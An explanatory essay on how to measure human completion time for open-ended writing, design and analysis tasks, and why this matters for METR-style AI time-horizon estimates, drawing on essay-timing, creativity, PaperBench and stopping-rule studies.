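# Measuring human completion time for writing, design and analysis that has no fixed endpoint

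## What a time horizon measures and why it needs a finished task

A time horizon expresses an AI system's capability as a length of human work. It is the human time for tasks that the system completes with a set probability, which is 50% unless otherwise stated. Human time is the working time a skilled person needs for a task, as recorded or estimated in a study. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, turned this idea into a measurement in 2025, almost entirely with software tasks.

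Software tasks like METR's end when the program works or the bug is fixed. Much professional work has no such endpoint. A consultant can always do more interviews for a report, and a designer can always try another layout. How long this work takes depends on how good it has to be and who decides that, so measuring a time horizon for reports, designs or analyses requires choices that aren't needed when a test can show the work is finished.

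### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably holds a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

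METR first hired professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST tasks, it paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had been able to time properly.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times for each task. If three people need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of those times, about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. METR researcher David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take much longer than others, and METR did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate.

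Kwa and colleagues exclude failed attempts altogether, which is a more questionable choice. They explain that they had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time, and that many failures had causes that seemed irrelevant to AI systems, such as boredom, an interruption, or a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. They also concede that the choice makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the attempts at those tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend looks much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

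Next come the AI systems. Each one attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its current measurements. Every run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits this formula to the results of each system:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

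Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the system completes a task, and $t$ is the human time of that task. The other two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, are fitted separately for each AI system so that the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded successes and failures. The logistic function, $\sigma$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

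The formula is easier to read in terms of log-odds. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Rewriting the formula this way removes the logistic function:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

The log-odds of success are a linear function of the logarithm of human time. They fall by $\beta$ for each one-unit rise in that logarithm, which is why $\beta$ is called the slope. When a task's human time $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

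Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about 39 minutes. They also found that a system's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio implies a slope of about 0.86 (the log-odds of 80%, $\log 4$, divided by $\log 5$). With that slope, the curve for o1 predicts an 80% chance of success on an 8-minute task, 50% on a 39-minute task, 42% on a 56-minute task and 10% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of human time cuts the odds of success by a little under half.

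A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI system works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, loosely describes the figure as depending on the longest task a model can complete. Tasks that take people the same time can differ enormously in how hard they are for an AI system, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results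 on the rest.

The straight line is an assumption, and the data fit it imperfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. Any reading of the curve depends on the tasks used to estimate it.

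### The check behind both numbers

The formula relates the human time $t$ to the probability of success $p$, and both depend on the scoring program that comes with each HCAST task. A person works on the task until the result seems right, then submits it, and METR uses the time only if the submission passes. (Where the program returns a score on a scale, METR sets a passing threshold.) METR uses the same program to judge whether the AI system succeeded. $t$ and $p$ therefore refer to the same achievement, so it makes sense to plot one against the other.

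An endpoint is a condition that makes a task finished, such as a passing test. METR's munge_data task has one. The worker receives example files in two formats and has to infer the rules that convert one into the other, then write a Python script to do it. Skilled people take 56 minutes. The task is finished once the script converts the files correctly, so nobody has to ask how good a conversion the client wanted. Another hour of polishing would make no difference to the result, and a script that converts the files wrongly fails however elegant it is.

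Suppose a company asks an analyst for a report on the market for home heat pumps. In four hours, the analyst could hand over a few pages of published sales figures. In a week, they could also interview installers and compare the main manufacturers. In a month, they could add a survey of homeowners and a forecast with tested assumptions. All three are market reports, and each is better than the one before, but the request doesn't specify how good a report must be to count as finished.

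This task is open-ended, meaning that more work can always improve the result, so nothing in the task itself determines when it is finished. It therefore has no single human time to put into the formula. For an AI system with a horizon of 16 hours and the slope from the example above, the formula predicts success 77% of the time if the heat pump report is a 4-hour task, but only 12% if it is a 160-hour task. The system and the wording of the request are the same in both cases. "Success" would also mean something different in each case, since a report that satisfies someone expecting four hours of work would probably disappoint someone expecting a month's.

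People take different amounts of time even when a task has an endpoint. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers of a METR software project and outside contractors fix the same problems in it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions got full marks. It therefore matters whose time a horizon represents, and METR says it is closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. Since the maintainer and the contractor had done the same thing, the contractor was simply slower. If one analyst spends 5 hours on a market report and another spends 81, nobody can tell from the times alone whether the second was slower or more thorough.

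Timing open-ended work requires a quality target and an evaluator. The quality target is the level of quality at which a piece of work counts as a success. The evaluator is the person, panel, rubric or model that judges whether the work reaches that level. In munge_data, the scoring program supplies both. For the market report, somebody has to choose them, and a different choice gives a different human time.

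METR's researchers know that their tasks avoid this difficulty. Rein said they concentrate on software partly because the dangers METR worries about most involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and because AI developers put much of their effort there. Another reason he gave is that code can check code, while it is very hard to write a program that verifies whether a piece of creative fiction is any good. Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring first among the ways their tasks differ from real work. They write that it restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgments.

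"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" rates the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of "messiness", including the absence of a way to check one's answer midway and uncertainty about what the scoring rewards. Each additional feature went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate on HCAST, beyond what a task's length would predict. Success rates nevertheless rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. That is mildly reassuring for generalising from the trend, but the comparison covers a limited range. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. All the tasks, including the messiest, could also be scored by a program.

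### Month-long work and the limit of current measurements

This matters mainly because people use time horizons to predict when AI systems will be able to do long projects, as well as to compare systems on software. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extrapolated the trend to one month of human work, or 167 working hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029 and an earlier date if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They chose a month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would also surpass them at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Little of that work ends when a test passes, and much of what professionals do in a month is writing, design and analysis.

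Forecasters still rely heavily on the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Others, including Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, dispute the extrapolation, partly because tests that a machine can judge favour clearly defined work.

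Reliable measurements stop well short of a month of work. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month of work is about ten times that. Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they are difficult to build. To measure a long horizon well, researchers need many tasks of about that length and long human attempts at each one. The lack of a fixed endpoint adds to the difficulty. Kwa and colleagues point out that success criteria for realistic, difficult tasks are often so complex that a person has to do the grading.

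METR has since moved in that direction. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, AI systems had to design evaluations of other AI systems. No program could judge those designs, so METR's researchers judged them and considered none of them useful.

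## How quality grows with the time spent

A quality-time curve shows the expected quality of a person's work after each amount of time spent on it. If the task has an endpoint, as munge_data does, one person's curve is a single step from failure to success. If the task is open-ended, the curve can keep rising, and the human time is the time it takes to reach the quality target. The shape of the curve determines how much the human time changes with the target.

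### A higher target multiplies the time

In a logarithmic curve, each doubling of time adds the same amount of quality:

$$Q(t) = a + b \ln t$$

Here $t$ is the time in hours, $a$ is the quality after one hour, and $b$ sets how quickly quality rises. Going from one hour to two adds $b \ln 2$, and so does going from 50 hours to 100. Solving for $t$ gives the human time for a target $q$:

$$t(q) = e^{(q-a)/b}$$

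If somebody raises the target by $d$ points, the human time becomes

$$t(q+d) = e^{(q+d-a)/b} = t(q)\cdot e^{d/b}$$

Raising the target adds points but multiplies time, and the multiplier is the same wherever the target started.

In an invented example, an evaluator scores a policy report out of 100. The report reaches 60 after one hour of work and gains 5 points with each doubling of time, so it reaches 70 after 4 hours, 75 after 8 and 80 after 16. Here $b$ is $5/\ln 2$, or about 7.2, so raising the target by 10 points multiplies the human time by $e^{10/7.2}$, which is 4. One extra point takes 15% more time. The task's "length" is therefore 4, 8 or 16 hours for a target of 70, 75 or 80. For the AI system in the heat pump example, the predicted chance of success would be 77%, 64% or 50%, respectively.

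The effect is stronger when extra work adds less quality. A 10-point rise in the target would double the human time if each doubling of time added 10 points, but would multiply it by 16 if each doubling added 2.5. Human time is therefore hardest to measure for work that improves slowly, because a small disagreement about the target becomes a large disagreement about hours.

A logarithmic curve cannot continue forever on a scale that ends at 100. Quality may instead level off at a ceiling because the writer has used all the available evidence or reached the limit of their ability. Suppose the policy report again scores 60 after one hour, but every four hours of further work halve the gap between its score and 80. The writer then needs about 18 hours in total to reach 79 and can never reach 81.

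Progress can also be uneven. An analyst might spend most of a day on a report whose score stays at 65 and then, in the tenth hour, discover that the official figures count some households twice. Correcting the error changes the report's conclusion and raises the score to 80. The human time is therefore ten hours whether the target is 70, 75 or 80.

| Quality target | 5 points per doubling | Ceiling at 80 | Jump in the tenth hour |
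|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2 hours | 2.7 hours | 2 hours |
| 70 | 4 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 75 | 8 hours | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 79 | 14 hours | 18 hours | 10 hours |
| 85 | 32 hours | never | later, if ever |

Between the first hour and the eighth, the logarithmic curve and the curve with a ceiling differ by at most about two points. A researcher who watched people for a single working day could hardly tell the curves apart, yet a score of 85 takes 32 hours on the logarithmic curve and is never reached on the other. Averages can also hide jumps in individual scores. If some analysts find the error after 3 hours, some after 30 and some never, their average score rises gradually even though no individual analyst's score does.

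The logarithmic formula also converts a gap between two people's scores into a ratio of their times. If one analyst's reports always score $g$ points higher than another's after the same number of hours, the better analyst reaches any target in a fraction $e^{-g/b}$ of the other's time. For the policy report, an analyst with a 10-point advantage needs a quarter of the time.

### Essays under different time limits

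Writing tests give some of the cleanest evidence because examiners can set the time and have trained readers score the results. For *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, Powers and Fowles (1997) recruited 304 people who had recently taken the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Each person wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, on questions such as whether progress just exchanges one problem for another. About half had the longer limit first. Two readers each scored every essay from 1 to 6, and the researchers added the two scores.

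The 60-minute essays scored 0.9 points (0.43 standard deviations) higher on average. Three quarters of the participants had considered 40 minutes enough, so the benefit was probably not limited to people who ran out of time.

If essay quality rises with the logarithm of time, this result implies a gain of about 1.5 points for each doubling of time. But a curve that levels off at a ceiling, or one that jumps at 50 minutes, could pass through the same two averages. The experiment shows that quality was still rising after 40 minutes, but little else about the shape of the curve.

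Differences between the writers were larger than the effect of time. Powers and Fowles compared 73 people who described themselves as fast writers and seldom felt pressed on timed tests with 55 who described themselves as slow and usually felt pressed. The fast group scored 1.46 points higher, or 0.71 standard deviations. On both pairs of topics, the fast writers' 40-minute essays scored higher on average than the slow writers' 60-minute essays (8.5 against 7.7, and 8.2 against 7.4). If each doubling of time adds 1.5 points, the slow writers would have needed nearly twice as long to catch up.

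The fast writers may have been better writers. They also had higher GRE verbal scores, and Powers and Fowles could not separate speed from ability. This matters little for estimating human time, because either one lets a person reach the same quality sooner. They found no evidence that the extra 20 minutes helped any group more than another. That is consistent with people having different starting points $a$ but a similar rate of gain $b$, although the groups were small and their averages were noisy. The time limit explained only 4% of the variation in scores on the first essay and 6% on the second. Self-described speed explained another 6% on each essay, so most of the variation came from other factors.

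In most other experiments, more time also helped a little. Hale (1992), in *Effects of Amount of Time Allowed on the Test of Written English*, had students write one essay in 30 minutes and another in 45. Powers and Fowles list this among several studies in which scores rose with time, but they also cite one by Livingston that detected no gain. They describe an experiment by Klein with the California bar examination, in which candidates who had 90 minutes instead of 55 did better on the essays but hardly any better on the multiple-choice questions. This makes sense, since a candidate who has marked the right answer can't improve it. In *How long should a writing task be*, Duolingo, which sells an English test, increased the time from 5 minutes to 20. People wrote only twice as many words, and their scores rose slightly.

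Much longer deadlines have improved essays surprisingly little. *What does time buy?* (Kroll, 1990, online since 2012) compared essays that 25 students of English as a second language wrote in class, with an hour to finish, and at home, with 10 to 14 days. The home essays scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few writers, the study could easily have missed an improvement of the size that Powers and Fowles found. It would have been less likely to miss the larger gain that the logarithmic curve predicts for much longer work. At 1.5 points per doubling of time, ten hours of work would add about 5 points to a one-hour essay, which is half the length of the GRE study's scoring scale.

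This could mean that the quality of student essays levels off soon after the first hour, or that the students did not work much longer at home than in class. Ten days is the time they had available, but a quality-time curve needs the hours they actually worked. Experiments that vary only the deadline can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Later ideas and the best idea

Designers often produce many options and keep one. More time can help them because later ideas are better than earlier ones, or because a larger collection is more likely to contain an excellent idea.

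Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, tested whether ideas get worse as people continue. They gave 24 students ten minutes to think of original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner, and then another ten minutes. The students averaged 21.8 ideas in the first period and 15.0 in the second. Outside raters judged originality on a scale from 1 (below average) to 3 (above average), and the mean rating rose from 1.76 to 1.88. In a larger online experiment with two four-minute periods, the originality of people's uses for a cardboard box rose from 1.77 to 1.83, and the quality of their slogans for a hamburger meal rose from 1.80 to 1.83.

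Ideas came more slowly but were slightly better. The gains were smaller than the usual differences between people: about 0.7 of the standard deviation between students in the first period for the Thanksgiving ideas, and about a quarter for the slogans.

The instructions changed the gain too. When Lucas and Nordgren asked for creative ways to use peanut butter, the creativity rating rose by 0.12 in the second period, compared with 0.24 from a lower start when they asked for common ways. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* reports weak evidence of a similar pattern. It suggests that people who aim for as many ideas as possible begin with obvious ones and turn to unusual ones when those run out, while people who aim to be creative look for unusual ideas from the start. The wording of a design brief could therefore change how quality grows with time, even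 when the problem and the time allowed are the same.

It is often better to measure the quality of the best idea than the average, because a client who wants one logo doesn't care about the 30 rejected ones. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas people have, how good they are on average and how widely they vary. Even if the average never improves, the best of 40 ideas will probably be better than the best of 20.

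This gives one possible explanation for a logarithmic curve. Suppose ideas vary randomly in quality and each extra point of quality makes an idea rarer by the same factor. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. If its average is $\beta$, the expected quality of the best of $n$ ideas is

$$\beta\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \approx \beta(\ln n + 0.58)$$

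A person who has ideas at a steady rate therefore gets a nearly logarithmic curve, with $b$ equal to $\beta$. If quality instead follows a bell curve, the best of 10, 20 and 40 ideas is expected to lie 1.54, 1.87 and 2.16 standard deviations above the average, respectively, so each doubling of the number of ideas adds slightly less than the one before. If no idea can exceed some maximum quality, the curve has a ceiling. If a few very rare ideas are far better than the rest, quality can grow faster than the logarithm of time. A slowing rate of ideas, as in the Thanksgiving experiment, would flatten any of these curves.

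An individual's best idea so far improves in jumps. If the ideas all come from the same distribution, the hundredth has a 1% chance of beating the previous 99. The best of a student's roughly 37 Thanksgiving ideas would fall in the second ten minutes about 41% of the time, because 41% of the ideas came then. Someone who produced 37 ideas would have a new best idea only about four times on average, counting the first. Many people's jumps average out to a smooth curve, but a single designer may work for hours without improving on an early sketch.

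All this assumes that people can recognise their best idea. Girotra and colleagues asked 44 students in a product design course to think of new sports products and products for student rooms. The students worked in groups of four, either together for 30 minutes or alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Each group then ranked its five best ideas. Forty-one business students rated the business value of the 443 ideas, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy the products.

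The groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same total time, and their best five were better. But all the groups were poor at picking their best ideas: their rankings had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the independent ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Girotra and colleagues compared the ideas the groups had selected, rather than the best they had produced, the advantage in business value was no longer statistically significant.

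Poor selection flattens the quality-time curve. If quality and the designer's opinion of it both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, choosing the designer's favourite captures only a fifth of the gain from having more ideas. On a logarithmic curve, this cuts $b$ to a fifth, so a higher target that used to multiply human time by 4 now multiplies it by $4^5$, or about a thousand. Professional designers can build prototypes and test them on customers, so they should choose better than students with five minutes to rank their ideas. For this reason, professionals probably spend some of their extra time choosing among ideas.

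Girotra and colleagues did not vary how long people worked, so their results support the account of where a best idea comes from but do not show how quality changes with time. They found large differences in performance between people. The sessions in these experiments lasted half an hour or less. Kellogg Insight (2016), the research magazine of Nordgren's business school, cautions that it is unclear whether the findings about persistence hold over hours, days or weeks.

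### Engineering research over hours and weeks

Growth in quality over longer periods is easier to observe in engineering tasks with a numerical score. METR's cuda_backtesting task, which has a human time of eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. That target gives the task an endpoint, but a tenfold or hundredfold target would give it a different human time.

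RE-Bench, the set of seven machine learning research problems among METR's tasks, has open-ended scoring. Wijk and colleagues built it in 2024, and most of its tasks come with a program that scores the current solution. Kwa and colleagues count every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and use the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours as the passing mark. The eight-hour length was therefore chosen rather than measured from when people finished. Choosing four hours or 32 would have given the same problems a different length and passing mark.

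In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They asked eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning to reproduce the results of published papers from scratch. The participants made three separate attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks and recording their hours. The researchers graded each attempt against a detailed list of requirements weighted by importance, such as having trained a certain model with the settings given in the paper. With these lists, they could grade unfinished work at several points. The full benchmark has 20 papers and 8,316 requirements.

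Human scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because people were still reading the paper. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored higher at the beginning but mostly stopped improving after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues note that Wijk and colleagues had found the same pattern on RE-Bench, where AI systems led early and people led when both had more time. These AI results are now out of date. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average of 33.7% on PaperBench for a system called AiScientist, compared with 21.0% for the best model in the main 2025 test. The human results are still informative about how people's work improves with time.

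They fit the uneven shape better than a plain logarithmic curve, which rises fastest at the start. On a task like this, a person has to understand the paper and set up the experiments before much of the work can earn credit. Once the quality target is below what a person can achieve just after that preparation, lowering it further saves little time. If reading and setting up take six hours, even a very modest reproduction takes more than six.

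The later part of the PaperBench curve should be read with some caution. After one week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued, so the long-run scores describe the strongest performers and make a given quality seem quicker for people to reach. Working time also included hours when a computer ran experiments unattended, even overnight, which has the opposite effect.

Large differences between people also appear in engineering. Kwa and colleagues compared software repairs and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If quality rose by 5 points with each doubling of time, as in the policy report, someone who takes 5 to 18 times as long would hand in work that is 12 to 21 points worse after the same number of hours. That is more than the difference between the 4-hour report and the 16-hour one.

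## When people stop working on something that could be better

A quality-time curve shows how good a report could be after any number of hours, but not when the analyst should hand it over. The stopping time is when they actually do. In munge_data, people can stop once the script converts the files correctly. On an open-ended task, the stopping time depends on what the analyst thinks another hour would achieve and what else they could do with it. The recorded hours therefore reflect the analyst's decision to stop, and the task only indirectly.

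### Weighing another hour against its cost

A sensible rule is to keep working as long as the expected improvement is worth the extra time and effort. Computer scientists face the same choice with anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and usually find a better one if they run longer. The system must decide when to interrupt the algorithm "and act on the current solution" (*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*).

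For the logarithmic curve, $Q = a + b \ln t$, the rule gives a definite answer. Suppose each point of quality is worth $v$ dollars to the client and each hour of work costs $w$ dollars, including the value of whatever else the analyst could have done. The net value of the report after $t$ hours is

$$N(t) = v(a + b \ln t) - wt$$

An extra moment of work changes the net value at the rate

$$N'(t) = \frac{vb}{t} - w$$

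The gain, $vb/t$, shrinks as the hours accumulate, while the cost stays the same. The analyst should stop when the two are equal:

$$t^* = \frac{vb}{w}$$

In the policy-report example, $b$ is about 7.2. If a point is worth \$100 and an hour costs \$90, the analyst should stop after 8 hours, with a score of 75. If the report informs a bigger decision and each point is worth \$200, they should stop after 16 hours, with a score of 80. Doubling the value of a point doubles the length of the same task. For an AI system with a 16-hour horizon and the slope used earlier, the predicted chance of success falls from 64% to 50% only because the client has more to gain.

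The best time to stop does not depend on the analyst's starting level, $a$. Someone whose reports always score 10 points higher should also stop after 8 hours, provided their time costs the same, and hand in a better report. If both analysts had to reach the same quality, that person would finish in a quarter of the time. A researcher who lets people stop when they like could therefore find that experts and novices take equally long, even though the experts could match the novices' work much faster.

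Stopping at the wrong time also costs little. With the original stakes, stopping after 4 hours instead of 8 reduces the net value by about \$140, and continuing to 16 hours reduces it by about \$220, which is less than the cost of three hours' work. Reasonable people's completion times could therefore differ by a factor of four without any of them making a serious mistake.

The exact doubling depends on the logarithmic curve. On the curve that levels off at 80, the analyst should stop after about 9 hours, and doubling the stakes adds only 4 more. Uneven progress makes the decision harder. An analyst whose score hasn't risen since the second hour may see no reason to continue, and so never reach the tenth hour, when they would have raised it by finding an error. To decide well, they have to estimate how likely such a discovery is and how long it would take. Deciding when to stop a program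 is similarly difficult. *Meta-Level Control* criticises existing methods for relying on a lot of preparation beforehand, and proposes predicting a program's further progress while it runs.

### Standards that fall as time passes

People rarely know how much an extra point of quality is worth or how the quality of their own work changes with time. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people often look for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible one, and stop when they find it. He called this satisficing. An analyst who considers a score of 75 good enough stops at 75, however long it takes. Higher stakes lengthen the work only if they raise that standard.

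In one psychological model of learning and problem solving, people continue until their confidence reaches a level they set beforehand. If the model were right, people would be about equally confident in their quick and slow answers. But in many experiments, they are less confident in the slow ones. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed the diminishing criterion model to explain this. In this model, people become more confident as they work on a problem, but the longer they work, the less confidence they require to stop.

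Ackerman gave 44 students 30 word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). The students rated their confidence out of 100 after three seconds and then every 15 seconds. Their confidence usually rose during a puzzle, but they were least confident in the answers that took them longest. In one group, average confidence was 33 at the start of the puzzles in the second-fastest quarter, and the students kept working. It was also 33 at the end of the puzzles in the slowest quarter, when the students submitted their answers. Half the students could answer "don't know", and 19 of those 22 did so at least once, but they still submitted slow answers in which they had little confidence.

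Another explanation is that people take their own slowness as a sign of difficulty and lose confidence. Ackerman (2026) replies in *It's Time to Opt Out* that this should produce a stronger link between time and confidence than experiments usually find. Lowering one's standard over time can also be rational. If someone has searched for a long time without success, the problem is probably hard for them, so another minute is worth less than it seemed at the start.

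Word puzzles take about a minute and have correct answers, so they are a weak guide to a week's work on a report. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, also applied the model to real web searches. These are somewhat closer to open-ended work because the searcher can always read another page.

How people decide when to stop determines whether differences in ability show up in the hours they spend or in the quality of their work. Suppose a weaker analyst always scores 10 points lower on the policy report than a stronger one after the same number of hours. In this invented comparison, the falling standard for stopping starts at 79 and drops by half a point an hour.

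| How the analyst decides to stop | Stronger analyst | Weaker analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the gain with the cost | 8 hours, score 75 | 8 hours, score 65 |
| Stops at a fixed standard of 75 | 8 hours, score 75 | 32 hours, score 75 |
| Accepts less as time passes | 8 hours, score 75 | 17 hours, score 70 |

With a falling standard, the weaker analyst works about twice as long as the stronger one and still hands in a worse report. The weaker analyst would need four times as long to produce equally good work, so comparing only their hours understates the difference between them.

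### Work that fills the time available

In 1955, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that work expands to fill the time available for it. TIME magazine described an experiment by the psychologist Elliot Aronson that tested this idea. He gave some students 5 minutes to prepare a talk about smoking and others 15, then gave both groups a similar task with no time limit. The students who had been given 5 minutes finished within 5 minutes again, while those who had been given 15 took 8 minutes on average.

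The stopping rule does not easily explain this result, because both groups had the same freedom on the second job. According to TIME, the students with the longer allowance had decided that the job required more time. They may also have prepared better talks, but the magazine gives no measure of quality.

In *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999) wrote that no one had yet demonstrated the law in individuals without experimental artefacts. They told undergraduates to expect four sets of photographs of faces to judge by a subjective criterion. Before the third set, they told some of the students that the fourth was cancelled. Those students spent longer on the third set than the others did. The researchers found the same effect in two exact replications and in a fourth study with a different design. Here the stopping rule does offer an explanation,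 since students with less work ahead gave up less by spending an extra minute on the photographs.

Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, found no clear effect of time limits on how long people spent on a digital jigsaw puzzle. They gave 116 people the same puzzle with a 5-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit. The average times were 2.24, 2.75 and 2.23 minutes, and the differences were not statistically significant. Everyone received \$3 and could leave after finishing.

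This doesn't refute the earlier experiments. People can use ten more minutes to improve a talk, but they can't improve a completed jigsaw, so the time limit could only have an effect on the jigsaw task by making them work more slowly. The difference suggests that time limits matter most for open-ended tasks, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

### Four kinds of duration

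Researchers use "how long a task takes" for four different quantities. The time to reach a target is the time until the work meets a standard set in advance, such as the target scores on HCAST tasks. The time at voluntary stopping is how long people work before deciding they have done enough, as Aronson's students did on the second job. The time allowed is chosen by whoever sets the task, such as Kroll's 10 to 14 days for an essay at home or the eight hours that METR assigns to every RE-Bench task. The time estimated afterwards comes from memory or judgment. For the 21 HCAST tasks without usable timings, Kwa and colleagues estimated times from less formal trial runs and from similar tasks that people had completed.

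All four can apply to a single piece of work. An analyst might need 16 hours to bring the policy report to a score of 80, but stop after 8. The client might have allowed a 40-hour week, and a month later the analyst might remember spending a day and a half. An AI system with a 16-hour horizon has a predicted chance of success of 50% if the task length is recorded as 16 hours, 64% if it is recorded as 8, and 31% if it is recorded as 40.

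People's estimates of how long something took can be systematically wrong. In *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019), people watched videos and experienced other short stimuli, then estimated how long each had lasted. The first estimate influenced all the later ones. If the same thing happens over longer periods, when a professional estimates the hours spent on ten past projects, an early mistake could bias the rest of the estimates.

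A longer deadline can also raise people's estimates of how long others will take. Goswami and Urminsky asked a separate group to estimate the average time for the jigsaw, and offered them up to \$1 for accuracy. The average estimate was 3.49 minutes when the limit was 5 minutes and 6.89 minutes when it was 15, although the estimators knew that the researchers had assigned the limits at random. The actual average times differed by only half a minute.

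Work logs aren't always precise either. Shape of Code's *Why is actual implementation time often reported in whole hours?* (2025) and earlier posts on the blog examine records from software projects. Developers reported spending exactly one hour on 44% of the tasks they had estimated would take one hour. They may have filled the remaining minutes, hurried to finish within the hour, or rounded the figure. The available data were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

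Even an accurately measured completion time may include time that has little to do with the difficulty of the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers.

### What people are paid to do

METR gave contractors from the same pool two kinds of instruction. On HCAST, they had to reach a target score, with bonuses for success and speed, so their times show how quickly they reached that level. Exceeding the target earned nothing extra, which gave them good reason to submit as soon as they thought the work would pass. On RE-Bench, they had eight hours to get the highest score they could, so their scores show how far they got in that time.

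Bonuses also affect when people give up. Suppose a contractor would earn \$200 for passing a task and could earn \$60 an hour on other tasks. If the task pays nothing else and they look only one hour ahead, they should continue only while their chance of passing in the next hour is above 30%. Below that, leaving pays better even if they would eventually have solved the task.

Kwa and colleagues think their payment scheme had this kind of effect. They paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, so they might have expected a human time horizon of about eight hours. When they calculated it as they do for AI systems, they got only about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low because of the incentives. For similar reasons, Epoch AI cautions against using the contractors' success rate of about 50% on one-hour tasks to excuse unreliable AI systems.

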